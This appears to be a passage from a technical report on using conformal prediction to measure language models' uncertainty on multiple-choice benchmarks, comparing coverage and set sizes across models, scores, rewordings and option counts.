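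An average can also hide differences between questions. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting the number of sets of each size, because a good procedure gives small sets to easy questions and large ones to hard questions. They also suggest computing coverage separately for small, medium and large sets and reporting the lowest rate. If single-option sets contain the right answer 75% of the time and three-option sets 99% of the time, the overall rate may still be 90%, even though the single-option sets are less reliable than that figure suggests.

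### How far coverage can drift from the target

The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that chance might have produced, but an evaluator normally has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses this limit. The true coverage of any one cut-off follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the nine-question example this is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of .80 and a standard deviation of .12, so the cut-off of .30 could easily have a true coverage of 68% or 92%.

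Marques computed how many calibration questions it takes to keep the true coverage close to the target. These are the numbers for a target of 90% and a 95% chance of staying within the stated distance:

| Distance from 90% | Calibration questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 14 |
| 5 points | 128 |
| 1 point | 3,448 |
| 0.5 points | 13,821 |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 questions for most purposes, which usually keeps true coverage between 88% and 92%.

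The observed coverage rate varies a little more, because the test set is finite too. With n calibration and m test questions, its standard deviation is approximately

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m))

Ye and colleagues used 10,000 questions per task, half for calibration and half for testing. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of measured coverage is √(.09 × .0004) = .006, or 0.6 points. Measured coverage would fall between 88.8% and 91.2% in about 95% of such evaluations, even with no faults in the procedure. A rate of 89.5% is no cause for concern, but 87% would point to a fault in the code or a difference between the calibration and test questions.

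Some of the MMLU subjects in the study by Kumar and colleagues have only about 100 questions, which left 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. The same formula gives coverage a standard deviation of 6 percentage points for one split of that size. Kumar and colleagues averaged the results of 100 random splits, which brought coverage close to 90% in every subject. Coverage averaged over random splits of the same questions has to come out near the target whatever the model does, because random splitting makes the questions exchangeable. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend the repeated test as a way to find programming errors.

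### Coverage and answer rate

In research on abstention, where a model may decline to answer, "coverage" instead means the share of questions the model answers. This report calls that share the answer rate. The matching error measure is risk, the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong.

An invented model answers ten questions. Ranked by the probability of its top option, they are .95 right, .90 right, .85 right, .80 right, .70 wrong, .65 right, .55 right, .50 wrong, .40 right and .35 wrong. The evaluator can let it answer only above a chosen probability:

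| Lowest probability for answering | Answer rate | Wrong among answered | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| .65 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| .50 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| none | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

In the abstention literature, a plot of risk against answer rate is called a risk-coverage curve. The curve stays low for longer when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Averaged over all ten possible answer rates, the risk for this model is 12.8%. The average would have been 6.5% if its three errors had been its three least confident answers, and about 30% if its confidence had been unrelated to correctness.

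Coverage above the target only means that the prediction sets are larger than the user asked for, so a higher coverage rate isn't always an improvement, unlike a higher answer rate at the same risk.

The two measures can differ widely for the same system. Sadinle and colleagues treat declining to answer as returning every option. If the invented model answers the six questions at .65 or above and returns all four options on the other four, its answer rate is 60% and its risk is 17%. Its coverage rate is 90%, because the set contains the correct answer on five of the six answered questions and on all four of the others. The average set size is (6 × 1 + 4 × 4)/10 = 2.2.

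Prediction sets can also be used to decide when a model should abstain. Kumar and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's top answer was less accurate when the prediction set was larger, and suggested passing questions with large sets to a person. But the coverage guarantee doesn't carry over to the questions that remain. Suppose 50 of 100 questions get a single-option set, 42 of which are correct, and 48 of the other 50 sets contain the correct answer. Overall coverage is 90%, but a user who accepts only the single answers is wrong 16% of the time. Anyone who needs a limit on that error rate has to measure it directly.

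### When a model gives no probabilities

Both scores need option probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The evaluator can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model answers the silver question 20 times and chooses silver 10 times, copper 6 times, gold 3 times and aluminium once, the estimates are .50, .30, .15 and .05. The temperature must be above 0, or almost all the estimates would be 0 or 1.

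Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculated in *API Is Enough* that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires (1.96 / (2 × .01))² = 9,604 replies per question, or 96 million for a test of 10,000 questions. With 20 replies, the same formula gives a margin of about 22 points, so copper's estimate of .30 is very rough. One fewer copper reply would lower it to .25 and remove copper from a set with a cut-off of .30.

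The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so it still holds when the scores are rough estimates, as long as the calibration and test questions are sampled in the same way. Su and colleagues note that conformal prediction depends on the ranking of the scores, not their exact values, so they settled for samples of around 30 replies. Rough estimates do make the prediction sets larger.

One problem is tied scores. Twenty replies allow only 21 possible frequencies, so many calibration answers have the same score. If the threshold falls on a shared score, every option with that score enters the prediction set, which pushes coverage above the target. Su and colleagues break ties with two further measures. Normalized entropy is high when the replies to a question are spread over many answers, and it separates answers to different questions that have the same frequency. Semantic similarity to the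 most common reply separates answers to the same question, though it makes more sense for free answers than for options such as "75" and "76".

The other problem is that the correct answer may never appear in the replies. A model that gives aluminium a probability of .06 will fail to mention it in 20 replies about 29% of the time (.94²⁰). Su and colleagues assign an infinite score to a calibration question whose correct answer is missing from the replies. If more than a share α of the calibration questions have infinite scores, the threshold is infinite too. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can then return all the options, which keeps the guarantee but makes the set useless. Free answers have no complete list to return, so the evaluator cannot reach the target without more replies.

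Sampled answer frequencies seem to work about as well as the model's real probabilities. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared the two on six open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 20 one-token replies per question at temperature 1.0. They computed the entropy of each model's answers (how evenly its probability spreads over the options) and used the AUROC to measure how well this separated wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so .5 is no better than chance. On average, the AUROC on MMLU was .673 with frequencies and .661 with real probabilities, and on MedQA it was .598 and .599, so both are weak signals. The paper's formula for the threshold rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) down, but it should round up, because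 rounding down can leave coverage below the target.

Sampling also suits models that reason before answering. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program reduces each full reply to one option and counts the options. The letter probabilities at the end of a single reply reflect only that reply's reasoning, so if the reasoning favors copper, nearly all the probability will go to copper. Twenty separate replies also show how often the reasoning leads to a different option. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, this means generating 200,000 full-length replies, so a developer with access to the model's probabilities may still prefer to read them directly.

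## What do coverage rate and set size say about a model's uncertainty?

After calibration, weak and strong models both reach about the target coverage, so only the set size can show how uncertain a model is.

The standard demonstration comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested open models from 2023 and early 2024. They took 10,000 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HaluDial (choosing a reply in a conversation) and HaluSum (choosing a summary of a document). Each question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. The target coverage was 90%. The researchers averaged their results over three prompts and over the two scores, LAC and APS. These are the five-benchmark averages for six of the 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters:

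| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, LAC | Coverage, APS | Set size, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 2.17 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 90.5% | 94.4% | 2.38 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 2.56 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 3.41 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 3.75 |

On single benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 24% to 92%, while coverage averaged over the LAC and APS scores stayed between 89.6% and 95.3%. Under LAC, Falcon-7B and Qwen-14B had almost the same coverage, although Falcon-7B's accuracy was at about chance level and Qwen-14B answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. Coverage was higher under APS because the version without a random number produces larger sets.

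Set size does differ between the models. MPT-7B and Falcon-7B have set sizes close to 3.6, the baseline for a model that can't tell the four ordinary options apart but rarely favors the two added ones.

Coverage far from the target is still a useful sign that something has gone wrong. When Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same five benchmarks, LAC covered 99.0% of the HaluDial questions with sets averaging 5.72 of the six options, although chance should rarely move coverage more than 1.5 points from the target. They also tried the negative logarithm of the option's probability as the score. It ranks options in the same order as LAC, so it should produce the same sets, and on the other four benchmarks it nearly did. On HaluDial, however, it gave 90.9% coverage and an average of 3.38 options. The likely cause is rounding. If an overconfident model gives some correct answers a probability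 of almost 0, a computer stores LAC's score, 1 minus that probability, as 1 or very nearly 1, and the resulting ties let in almost every option. The average of 5.72 is therefore probably a result of numerical error and shouldn't be read as the model's uncertainty.

### Can a more accurate model be less certain?

Ye and colleagues conclude that models with higher accuracy may show lower certainty, and cite four pairs in which the much more accurate model had the larger sets. Each pair can be checked in two ways with the data in their appendix, by using LAC alone or by leaving out the two added options. Each cell of the table lists the more accurate model first.

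| Benchmark and models | Accuracy | Set size as published | LAC alone | Without the two added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluDial: InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| MMLU: Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| HellaSwag: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| HaluSum: InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

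The HaluDial pair has the largest gap in accuracy, 19 points, but the two models' average set sizes differ by only 0.04. For a model near chance, the usual half-point drift in coverage changes the average set size by about 0.02, so the two models are practically tied in set size.

The HellaSwag reversal is larger, and APS causes it. At 91% accuracy, Qwen-14B could meet the 90% target by returning only its top answer, and under LAC it does almost exactly that. Under APS it returns an average of 3.03 options and covers 99.2% of the questions, while Yi-6B returns 2.22 and covers 94.9%. Ye and colleagues average the two scores to reduce the influence of either one, but the average retains the distortion from APS and hides that the two scores give opposite rankings of which model is more certain.

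The reversal on HaluSum remains under LAC but disappears when the added options are removed. InternLM-7B chose "I don't know" or "None of the above" for 4.3% of the questions, and these options must have appeared in many more of its prediction sets. A set containing one real answer and "I don't know" has the same size as a set containing two competing answers.

The added options also reverse which of two models has the larger sets, which the paper doesn't single out. On MMLU, Yi-6B was five points more accurate than Llama-2-13B but had larger LAC sets, 2.92 against 2.73. It also chose "I don't know" 5.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Llama-2-13B. Without the added options, and with both scores averaged, Yi-6B's sets are smaller, 2.41 against 2.92. Ye and colleagues say that the two options make the tasks harder without compromising the assessment, but these figures suggest that the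 options penalize models for expressing doubt.

Set size ranks models on a whole benchmark in mostly the same order as accuracy does. With the two options removed and results averaged over the five benchmarks, the two rankings of 17 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters differ only in one swap, between two models whose accuracies are about half a point apart, and a three-way tie in set size at 1.89 among Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B. In later studies, Yang and Liu found that better models reach the same coverage with smaller sets, and *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports that, among models that handle images as well as text, larger ones have smaller sets.

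The choice of score can also change the set of options returned for a single question. Ye and colleagues gave Yi-34B a question about muscle fatigue with three different prompts. With LAC, the set contained only the correct option, A, every time. With APS, it contained A, B and D for one prompt, A and "None of the above" for another, and A and "I don't know" for the third.

Ye and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, tends to enlarge the sets. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B were more accurate than the base models when given the same prompt format, but they had larger sets. The same averaging of scores may explain part of this, because a chat model that became more confident would get larger APS sets even if its ranking of the options had improved.

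### Set size on single questions

Accuracy gives one figure for a benchmark, but set size also varies from question to question, which gives it a use that accuracy doesn't have. Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's MMLU questions by set size and computed the accuracy of its top answer in each group:

| Options in the set | Accuracy, LAC | Accuracy, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
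| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | no such sets |

Larger sets go with less accurate answers under both LAC and APS, so a large set is a warning sign. But the accuracy at a given set size depends on the score. For three-option sets, it is 41% under LAC and 64% under APS.

LAC's single-option sets contain the right answer 80.4% of the time, well below the overall rate of about 90%. Part of this gap probably exists because the researchers put the model's top answer into every empty set.

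### Coverage by subject

Coverage can also fall short in hard subjects, and newer models' results can differ considerably between subjects. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B to give a probability for each option in MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects. They averaged the three models' probabilities, applied LAC and calibrated each subject separately. The table shows results for five of the subjects, from before the models saw each other's answers.

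| Subject | Coverage, 95% target | Set size, 95% target | Lowest probability kept | Set size, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 1.26 | .250 | 0.92 |
| Economics | 96.0% | 1.87 | .063 | 1.23 |
| Psychology | 94.7% | 2.59 | .046 | 1.50 |
| Engineering | 93.8% | 4.40 | .025 | 3.08 |
| Law | 97.6% | 6.99 | .020 | 3.76 |

Coverage varies by less than four points between subjects, but the sets for law contain more than five times as many options as those for mathematics. The subjects rank in the same order at both targets. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the Llama-2 models of different sizes ranked in the same order at every target from 70% to 95%.

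In law, the set had to include options that the models gave a probability of only .02, because correct answers often scored that low. In mathematics, the cut-off was .25. Without separate calibration, a shared cut-off of .05 would have dropped correct answers in law and added needless options in mathematics. Average coverage could still have been 95%, with law below that target and mathematics above it.

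When Ye and colleagues used one threshold for all five of their benchmarks, Qwen-14B's overall coverage barely changed, from 92.9% to 94.0%, but its sets grew from 2.17 to 2.39 options. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers and return a range of scores instead of a set of options. It similarly reports ranges that were wider than necessary on easy tasks. The standard procedure covered 99.0% of these tasks. Calibrating each difficulty group separately made their ranges 16.6% narrower, and the ranges still covered 97.5% of the easy tasks.

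Separate calibration leaves fewer questions per group. Wang, Xie and colleagues had between 399 and 676 test questions per MMLU-Pro subject. When they repeated the random split 20 times, average coverage stayed within 1.3 points of the target, but coverage varied across individual splits with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points.

### Is set size better than entropy?

Entropy needs only the option probabilities and no calibration set:

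H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For the original wording of the silver question, the probabilities of .50, .32, .12 and .06 give an entropy of 1.64 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives a perplexity of 3.1. With four options, perplexity ranges from 1 for complete certainty to 4 when all are equally likely, so it can serve as a kind of set size.

Ye and colleagues compared perplexity with the size of conformal prediction sets on InternLM-7B. The averages were nearly equal, at 3.40 for perplexity and 3.41 options for set size, but coverage was less consistent for sets based on perplexity. Those sets covered 83.4% of MMLU questions and 96.3% of HellaSwag questions, while the conformal sets covered between 90.1% and 93.3% on all five benchmarks.

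The difference arises because entropy doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If a model swapped the probabilities of silver and aluminium, and made a similar mistake on every other question, its entropy would stay the same but its accuracy would fall sharply. Calibration would then loosen the threshold and enlarge the sets, because the correct answers would have low probabilities. Calibration also helps correct for misleading confidence. When Ye and colleagues rescaled the option probabilities to make them sharper or flatter, which doesn't change the model's answers, perplexity changed greatly but conformal set size stayed fairly stable.

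These are good reasons to prefer set size for comparing different models or benchmarks, but it has almost no advantage for picking out the doubtful questions within one benchmark, since both measures summarize the same probabilities. Ye and colleagues also compared the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it was 8.35% for conformal prediction, 8.46% for entropy and 8.61% for the probability of the top option. On MMLU it was 15.83% for all three.

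Wang, Xie and colleagues had three models discuss each of 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions for several rounds, after which all three agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of them. A good warning rule should flag these answers but not the unanimous correct ones.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction set has more than one option | 81.9% | 31.9% |
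| Top probability below .95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The four rules perform about equally well, as the researchers acknowledge. They say the value of conformal prediction lies in its coverage guarantee and in the list of plausible options it gives a human reviewer.

The totals also combine subjects with very different results. In law, the rule based on set size flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the correct ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In mathematics, it flagged 0.6% of the correct answers, but only 4 of the 35 wrong ones. Set size therefore showed that law was harder than mathematics, but within each subject it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

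One reason may be that set size is a coarse measure. A non-empty set for a four-option question can have only four sizes, whereas entropy can take any value in its range. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) makes this objection and cites a 2025 study by Hagos and Lundström that found a weak or very weak correlation between set size and how ambiguous people considered an item.

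*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to treat smaller sets as a gain in information. It proves that when a classifier receives additional information, the reduction in set size lies between two quantities from a family of generalized entropies, apart from errors due to limited calibration data and imperfect models. Set size is still not equivalent to ordinary entropy, and in one of the paper's experiments the two measures could rank the usefulness of a classifier's inputs differently.

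### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before answering has no single set of option probabilities, because the probabilities change as it writes. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities:

before reasoning: P(the model will answer correctly | question)

after reasoning: P(the answer is correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Only the first describes how reliably the model reaches the right answer, because the second depends on one finished chain of reasoning. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) computes the option probabilities after every sentence of the reasoning, which would allow a different prediction set at each point.

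An evaluator has to choose the stopping point in advance and calibrate there. Wang, Xie and colleagues had the same problem with rounds of discussion, and calculated a separate threshold for each round. If the system stops as soon as a set shrinks to one option, the coverage guarantee no longer applies, because the stopping point depends on the sets.

Asking a model for its confidence avoids the need for its internal probabilities, but the stated confidence can be inflated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. The models scored between 16% and 29%, and their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Calibration would keep inflated confidence from lowering coverage,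 but if a model gives nearly every answer 95% confidence, the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones and the sets will be large.

Reading the token probabilities instead is also difficult. Karmakar and Chatterjee obtained them from a separate reply limited to one token. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the most probable option in that reply could differ from the final answer in the long one. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that models such as GPT-OSS may write formatting tokens or more reasoning before a requested confidence rating, so a one-token reply may not contain the rating.

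Sampling many complete answers avoids these problems but takes more compute. Ye and colleagues sampled 50 answers per MMLU question from two OpenAI models without access to their probabilities. Both models had about 90% coverage, but GPT-4's sets averaged 1.65 options and GPT-3.5's averaged 3.05. GPT-4 was also more accurate, at 81.8% compared with 63.0%. To check the method, they ran Qwen-72B both ways and got average sets of 2.43 options from sampling and 2.33 from its actual probabilities. These models answered without long reasoning, so 50 samples took far less compute than they would now.

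For that reason, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, looked for methods that need only one answer. They collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models of 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, and trained small classifiers to predict whether each final answer was correct, mostly from the models' internal states. The best AUROC was .672, from a classifier that read the text of the reasoning. The lowest expected calibration error, .148, came from a different method. Complicated designs did not reliably beat simple ones. Even a much better estimator of this kind would score only the chosen answer. That is enough to decide when a model should abstain, but a prediction set also needs scores for the other options.

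*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds sets of complete reasoning traces with their answers, rather than sets of answer options. On a test of mathematical questions about images, with a target of 60%, its sets for the model LMM-R1 averaged 2.76 traces, compared with 5.00 for an earlier method. Several traces can lead to the same answer, so these sizes can't be compared with the number of options in an ordinary set.

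The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B are the most useful here because they include a probability for every option. But the three models' probabilities were pooled, so the figures can't show which model was most certain. None of these studies ranks the frontier models of late 2026 by set size.

Such a ranking would also need a coverage target above 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 92% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so at a 90% target it would need little more than its top answer, as would any better model. In the mathematics results of Wang, Xie and colleagues, the average set had already fallen below one option because some sets were empty. A 99% target would bring back the differences, but the threshold would depend on the 1% of calibration questions where the model gave the listed answer the least probability. If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, a strong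 model's threshold will mostly reflect those faulty questions, and the sets will fill up with wrong options to which the model had correctly given little probability. Experts preparing MMLU-Pro found 350 errors, equal to about 4% of the roughly 8,000 questions kept from MMLU.

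## Do coverage and set size hold up when questions or options change?

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a random split of one benchmark provides. People word questions differently outside the benchmark, and evaluators often add options to make a test harder. Either change can make an existing threshold unsuitable.

### Rewording the test questions, or all of them

In the nine-score example, the target was 80% and the threshold was .70, so the prediction set kept every option with a probability of at least .30. Suppose rewording a question lowers the probability of its correct answer by .10, which raises that answer's score by .10. The correct answer then stays in the set only if its original score was .60 or less. Eight of the nine calibration scores are at or below .70, but only seven are at or below .60, so rewording would remove roughly one correct answer in nine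 from its set.

If the evaluator rewords the calibration questions too, all nine scores rise by .10, the threshold becomes .80, and coverage returns to the target. The calibration and test questions are exchangeable again because they have all gone through the same rewording. But the new threshold admits options with probabilities as low as .20, so the sets tend to grow.

Xin and colleagues tested both cases on seven benchmarks, using 3,000 calibration and 3,000 test questions from each and a coverage target of 90%. Every question had six options, including the two that Ye and colleagues add, which are never correct. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results with a logarithmic version of LAC, which scores each option as −log p instead of 1 − p.

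| Benchmark | Coverage, nothing reworded | Coverage, only test reworded | Coverage, all reworded | Set size, nothing reworded | Set size, only test reworded | Set size, all reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 2.17 | 2.55 | 2.58 |
| CosmosQA | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 1.57 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| HellaSwag | 89.8% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| HaluDial | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.37 |
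| HaluSum | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 2.57 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 87.7% | 91.0% | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| MedQA | 90.5% | 85.0% | 89.0% | 3.97 | 3.99 | 4.35 |

When calibration and test questions match, coverage stays within about 1.5 points of the target, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When only the test questions are reworded, coverage falls on five of the seven benchmarks, by 5.5 points on MedQA. On MMLU coverage holds, but the sets grow by 18%, probably because the model spread its probability more evenly over the options of reworded questions, so more options passed the threshold set on the original questions.

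The same pattern appears in other models. With ordinary LAC on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's coverage fell from 88.97% to 86.50% when only the test set was reworded. It returned to 88.87% when all the data was reworded, but the average set grew from 2.63 to 2.95 options. Coverage also fell for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 88.9% to 86.1% on CosmosQA.

Some of these losses may come from faulty rewordings. A language model reworded each question, and the procedure kept only the first sentence that ended in a question mark. If a rewording failed the automatic checks, the model tried again with a limit of 20 words. MedQA questions describe a patient at length, so these steps could easily remove details needed for the answer, which may be why MedQA lost the most coverage. Xin and colleagues checked how similar the rewordings were to the originals, but a rewording can score as similar even if it changes the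 correct answer.

Coverage can fall much further when calibration and use differ in other ways. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with 4-bit weights, a temperature of 0.5 and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings as the test and 63.9% when it used different ones.

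Temperature changes the option probabilities, so it can change which options are in the set. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns the silver question's .50, .32, .12 and .06 into .68, .28, .04 and .01. Copper, now at .28, drops out of the set because it is below the cut-off of .30. If copper were the correct answer, the set would no longer cover it.

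Doula and Mühlhäuser describe one remedy, which is to compute a threshold for each configuration and use the largest. This guarantees the target coverage for every configuration included, but it makes the sets larger. An evaluator could do the same with several styles of rewording, although the guarantee wouldn't extend to styles left out of the calibration.

### Why LAC's sets suddenly filled up

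When everything in MMLU was reworded, ordinary LAC's sets for Qwen3-8B grew from 2.18 options to 5.62 and coverage rose to 98.8%, while the logarithmic version gave 2.58 options and 90.4% coverage. The two scores rank options in the same order, so the difference is likely due to rounding, as in the earlier HaluDial result.

In the 16-bit format that many models use, the largest number below 1 is about .9995, so options with probabilities of .0001 and .0000001 would both get a LAC score of exactly 1. Their logarithmic scores, 9.2 and 16.1, would still be clearly different.

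The threshold can fall among such tied scores only if more than 10% of the correct answers have tiny probabilities, which is plausible for an overconfident model. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model in the same family, gave its top option a probability above .99 on 69% of English medical questions and was wrong on about a third of those. The correct answer therefore had a probability below .01 on 24% of all the English questions.

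LAC's other results also suggest that rewording wasn't the cause. On MedMCQA, the sets averaged 5.64 options with nothing reworded and 2.74 with everything reworded, the reverse of the pattern on MMLU. In a separate analysis of the unreworded MedMCQA questions, LAC's sets averaged only 2.45. A small change in the set-up could shift set sizes this much if the threshold was close to a large group of tied scores. The role of rounding is still an inference, and it may not be the whole explanation, because a threshold of exactly 1 would have put all six options in every set.

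### Averaging over rewordings

Averaging each option's raw probability over several rewordings of a question, a possible remedy for scores that shift with wording, made coverage worse. Xin and colleagues call this method SPUQ-adapt. When only the test questions were reworded, Qwen3-8B's coverage fell from 90.37% to 84.83% on MMLU and from 90.0% to 81.8% on MedQA. The MMLU sets also shrank, from 2.48 options to 2.21. One possible reason is that rewordings of an already reworded question resemble one another more than rewordings of the original do, so their average would be more sharply concentrated on a few options.

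The method that Xin and colleagues propose adds a small trained classifier:

1. A language model writes six rewordings of the question.
2. The model under test reads each rewording with its options, and the program records the model's last hidden state.
3. A two-layer neural network, trained on 4,000 questions with known answers from the same benchmark, turns each hidden state into option probabilities.
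4. Each option's score is 1 minus its probability, averaged over the six rewordings, and the usual calibration follows.

The ablation adds or removes one component at a time to show what each contributes. The results are averages over five benchmarks and three runs with Qwen3-8B, with calibration on the original questions and testing on reworded ones. The last column counts the options that enter or leave a question's set when its wording changes.

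| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size | Options changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, one wording | 65.7% | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's own, averaged over six | 65.5% | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on original questions, one wording | 79.8% | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on rewordings too, one wording | 80.4% | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
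| Same classifier, averaged over six | 80.3% | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The classifier alone accounts for about 97% of the reduction in set size. The starting set size of 2.89 probably includes LAC's inflated sets on HaluDial, but the classifier would still account for nearly all of the reduction if the starting point were the logarithmic version's average of about 2.4 options in the same setting. Averaging over six rewordings makes the sets 2% smaller and reduces the number of changed options by 16%. It also makes the system 23 to 83 times slower than asking the question once, mostly because writing the rewordings takes so long.

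The classifier has learned from the benchmark's own answers, so the smaller sets don't show that the original model was more certain than it had seemed. On HaluSum, the classifier raised accuracy from 59.7% to 94.4%. It can also learn that "I don't know" and "None of the above" are never correct, which seems to have happened with Phi-3-small on MMLU. The model's sets shrank from 5.65 options to 3.59, close to the baseline of 3.6 for guessing among the four ordinary options.

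The averaged score can keep the coverage guarantee even when only the test questions are reworded, but only if rewording an already reworded question produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as rewording the original. Real rewording models are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. If the two distributions of wordings differ by up to 2% on average in total variation (a standard measure of the distance between distributions), coverage with six rewordings could be off by as much as 12 percentage points.

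Measured coverage on reworded MMLU questions was 92.1% in the main comparison, 87.1% in a separate run, and 85.5% averaged over three further runs. The method makes sets smaller and steadier, but the evidence that it preserves coverage is mixed.

### Thresholds and the number of options

Adding options changes the scores more predictably than rewording does, because the same total probability is spread over more options. With the four-option threshold, LAC returned an empty set for the ten-option silver question. APS, with its four-option threshold of .95, returns too many options. Silver and copper together have a probability of .50, and if the other eight options have slightly different probabilities of about .06 each, APS returns nine options: silver, copper and seven of the eight. Neither the empty set nor the nine-option set is evidence of what the model knows about metals.

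Calibrating separately for each number of options solves this. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, did so for versions of MMLU with 4, 10 and 15 options and a coverage target of 95%. Coverage stayed between 94.1% and 96.1% for all three models they tested, all from 2024. The last column of the table gives accuracy after a second round of questioning.

| Model | Options | Accuracy | Set size | Share of options kept | Accuracy after re-asking |
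|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 4 | 64.0% | 2.56 | 64% | 63.8% |
| | 10 | 54.8% | 5.53 | 55% | 56.3% |
| | 15 | 52.0% | 7.69 | 51% | 54.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 70.3% | 2.21 | 55% | 69.1% |
| | 10 | 58.4% | 4.36 | 44% | 61.6% |
| | 15 | 53.5% | 6.64 | 44% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4 | 67.6% | 2.94 | 74% | 67.7% |
| | 10 | 53.8% | 7.79 | 78% | 53.9% |
| | 15 | 50.8% | 11.71 | 78% | 50.6% |

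When the number of options rose from 4 to 15, Llama-3's average set grew from 2.56 options to 7.69, but the share of options it kept fell from 64% to 51%. A reader who saw only the set sizes could conclude that the model had become much less certain. Gemma-2's share rose slightly, so with 15 options it kept about 50% more options than Llama-3, although the two models were about equally accurate.

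Comparing set sizes across studies can be even more misleading. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's sets on MMLU average 2.60 options at 95% coverage. In the study by Xin and colleagues, the same model's LAC sets on MMLU average 2.63 options at 89% coverage. These averages are almost identical, but they amount to 65% of the options in the first study, which used four per question, and 44% in the second, which used six.

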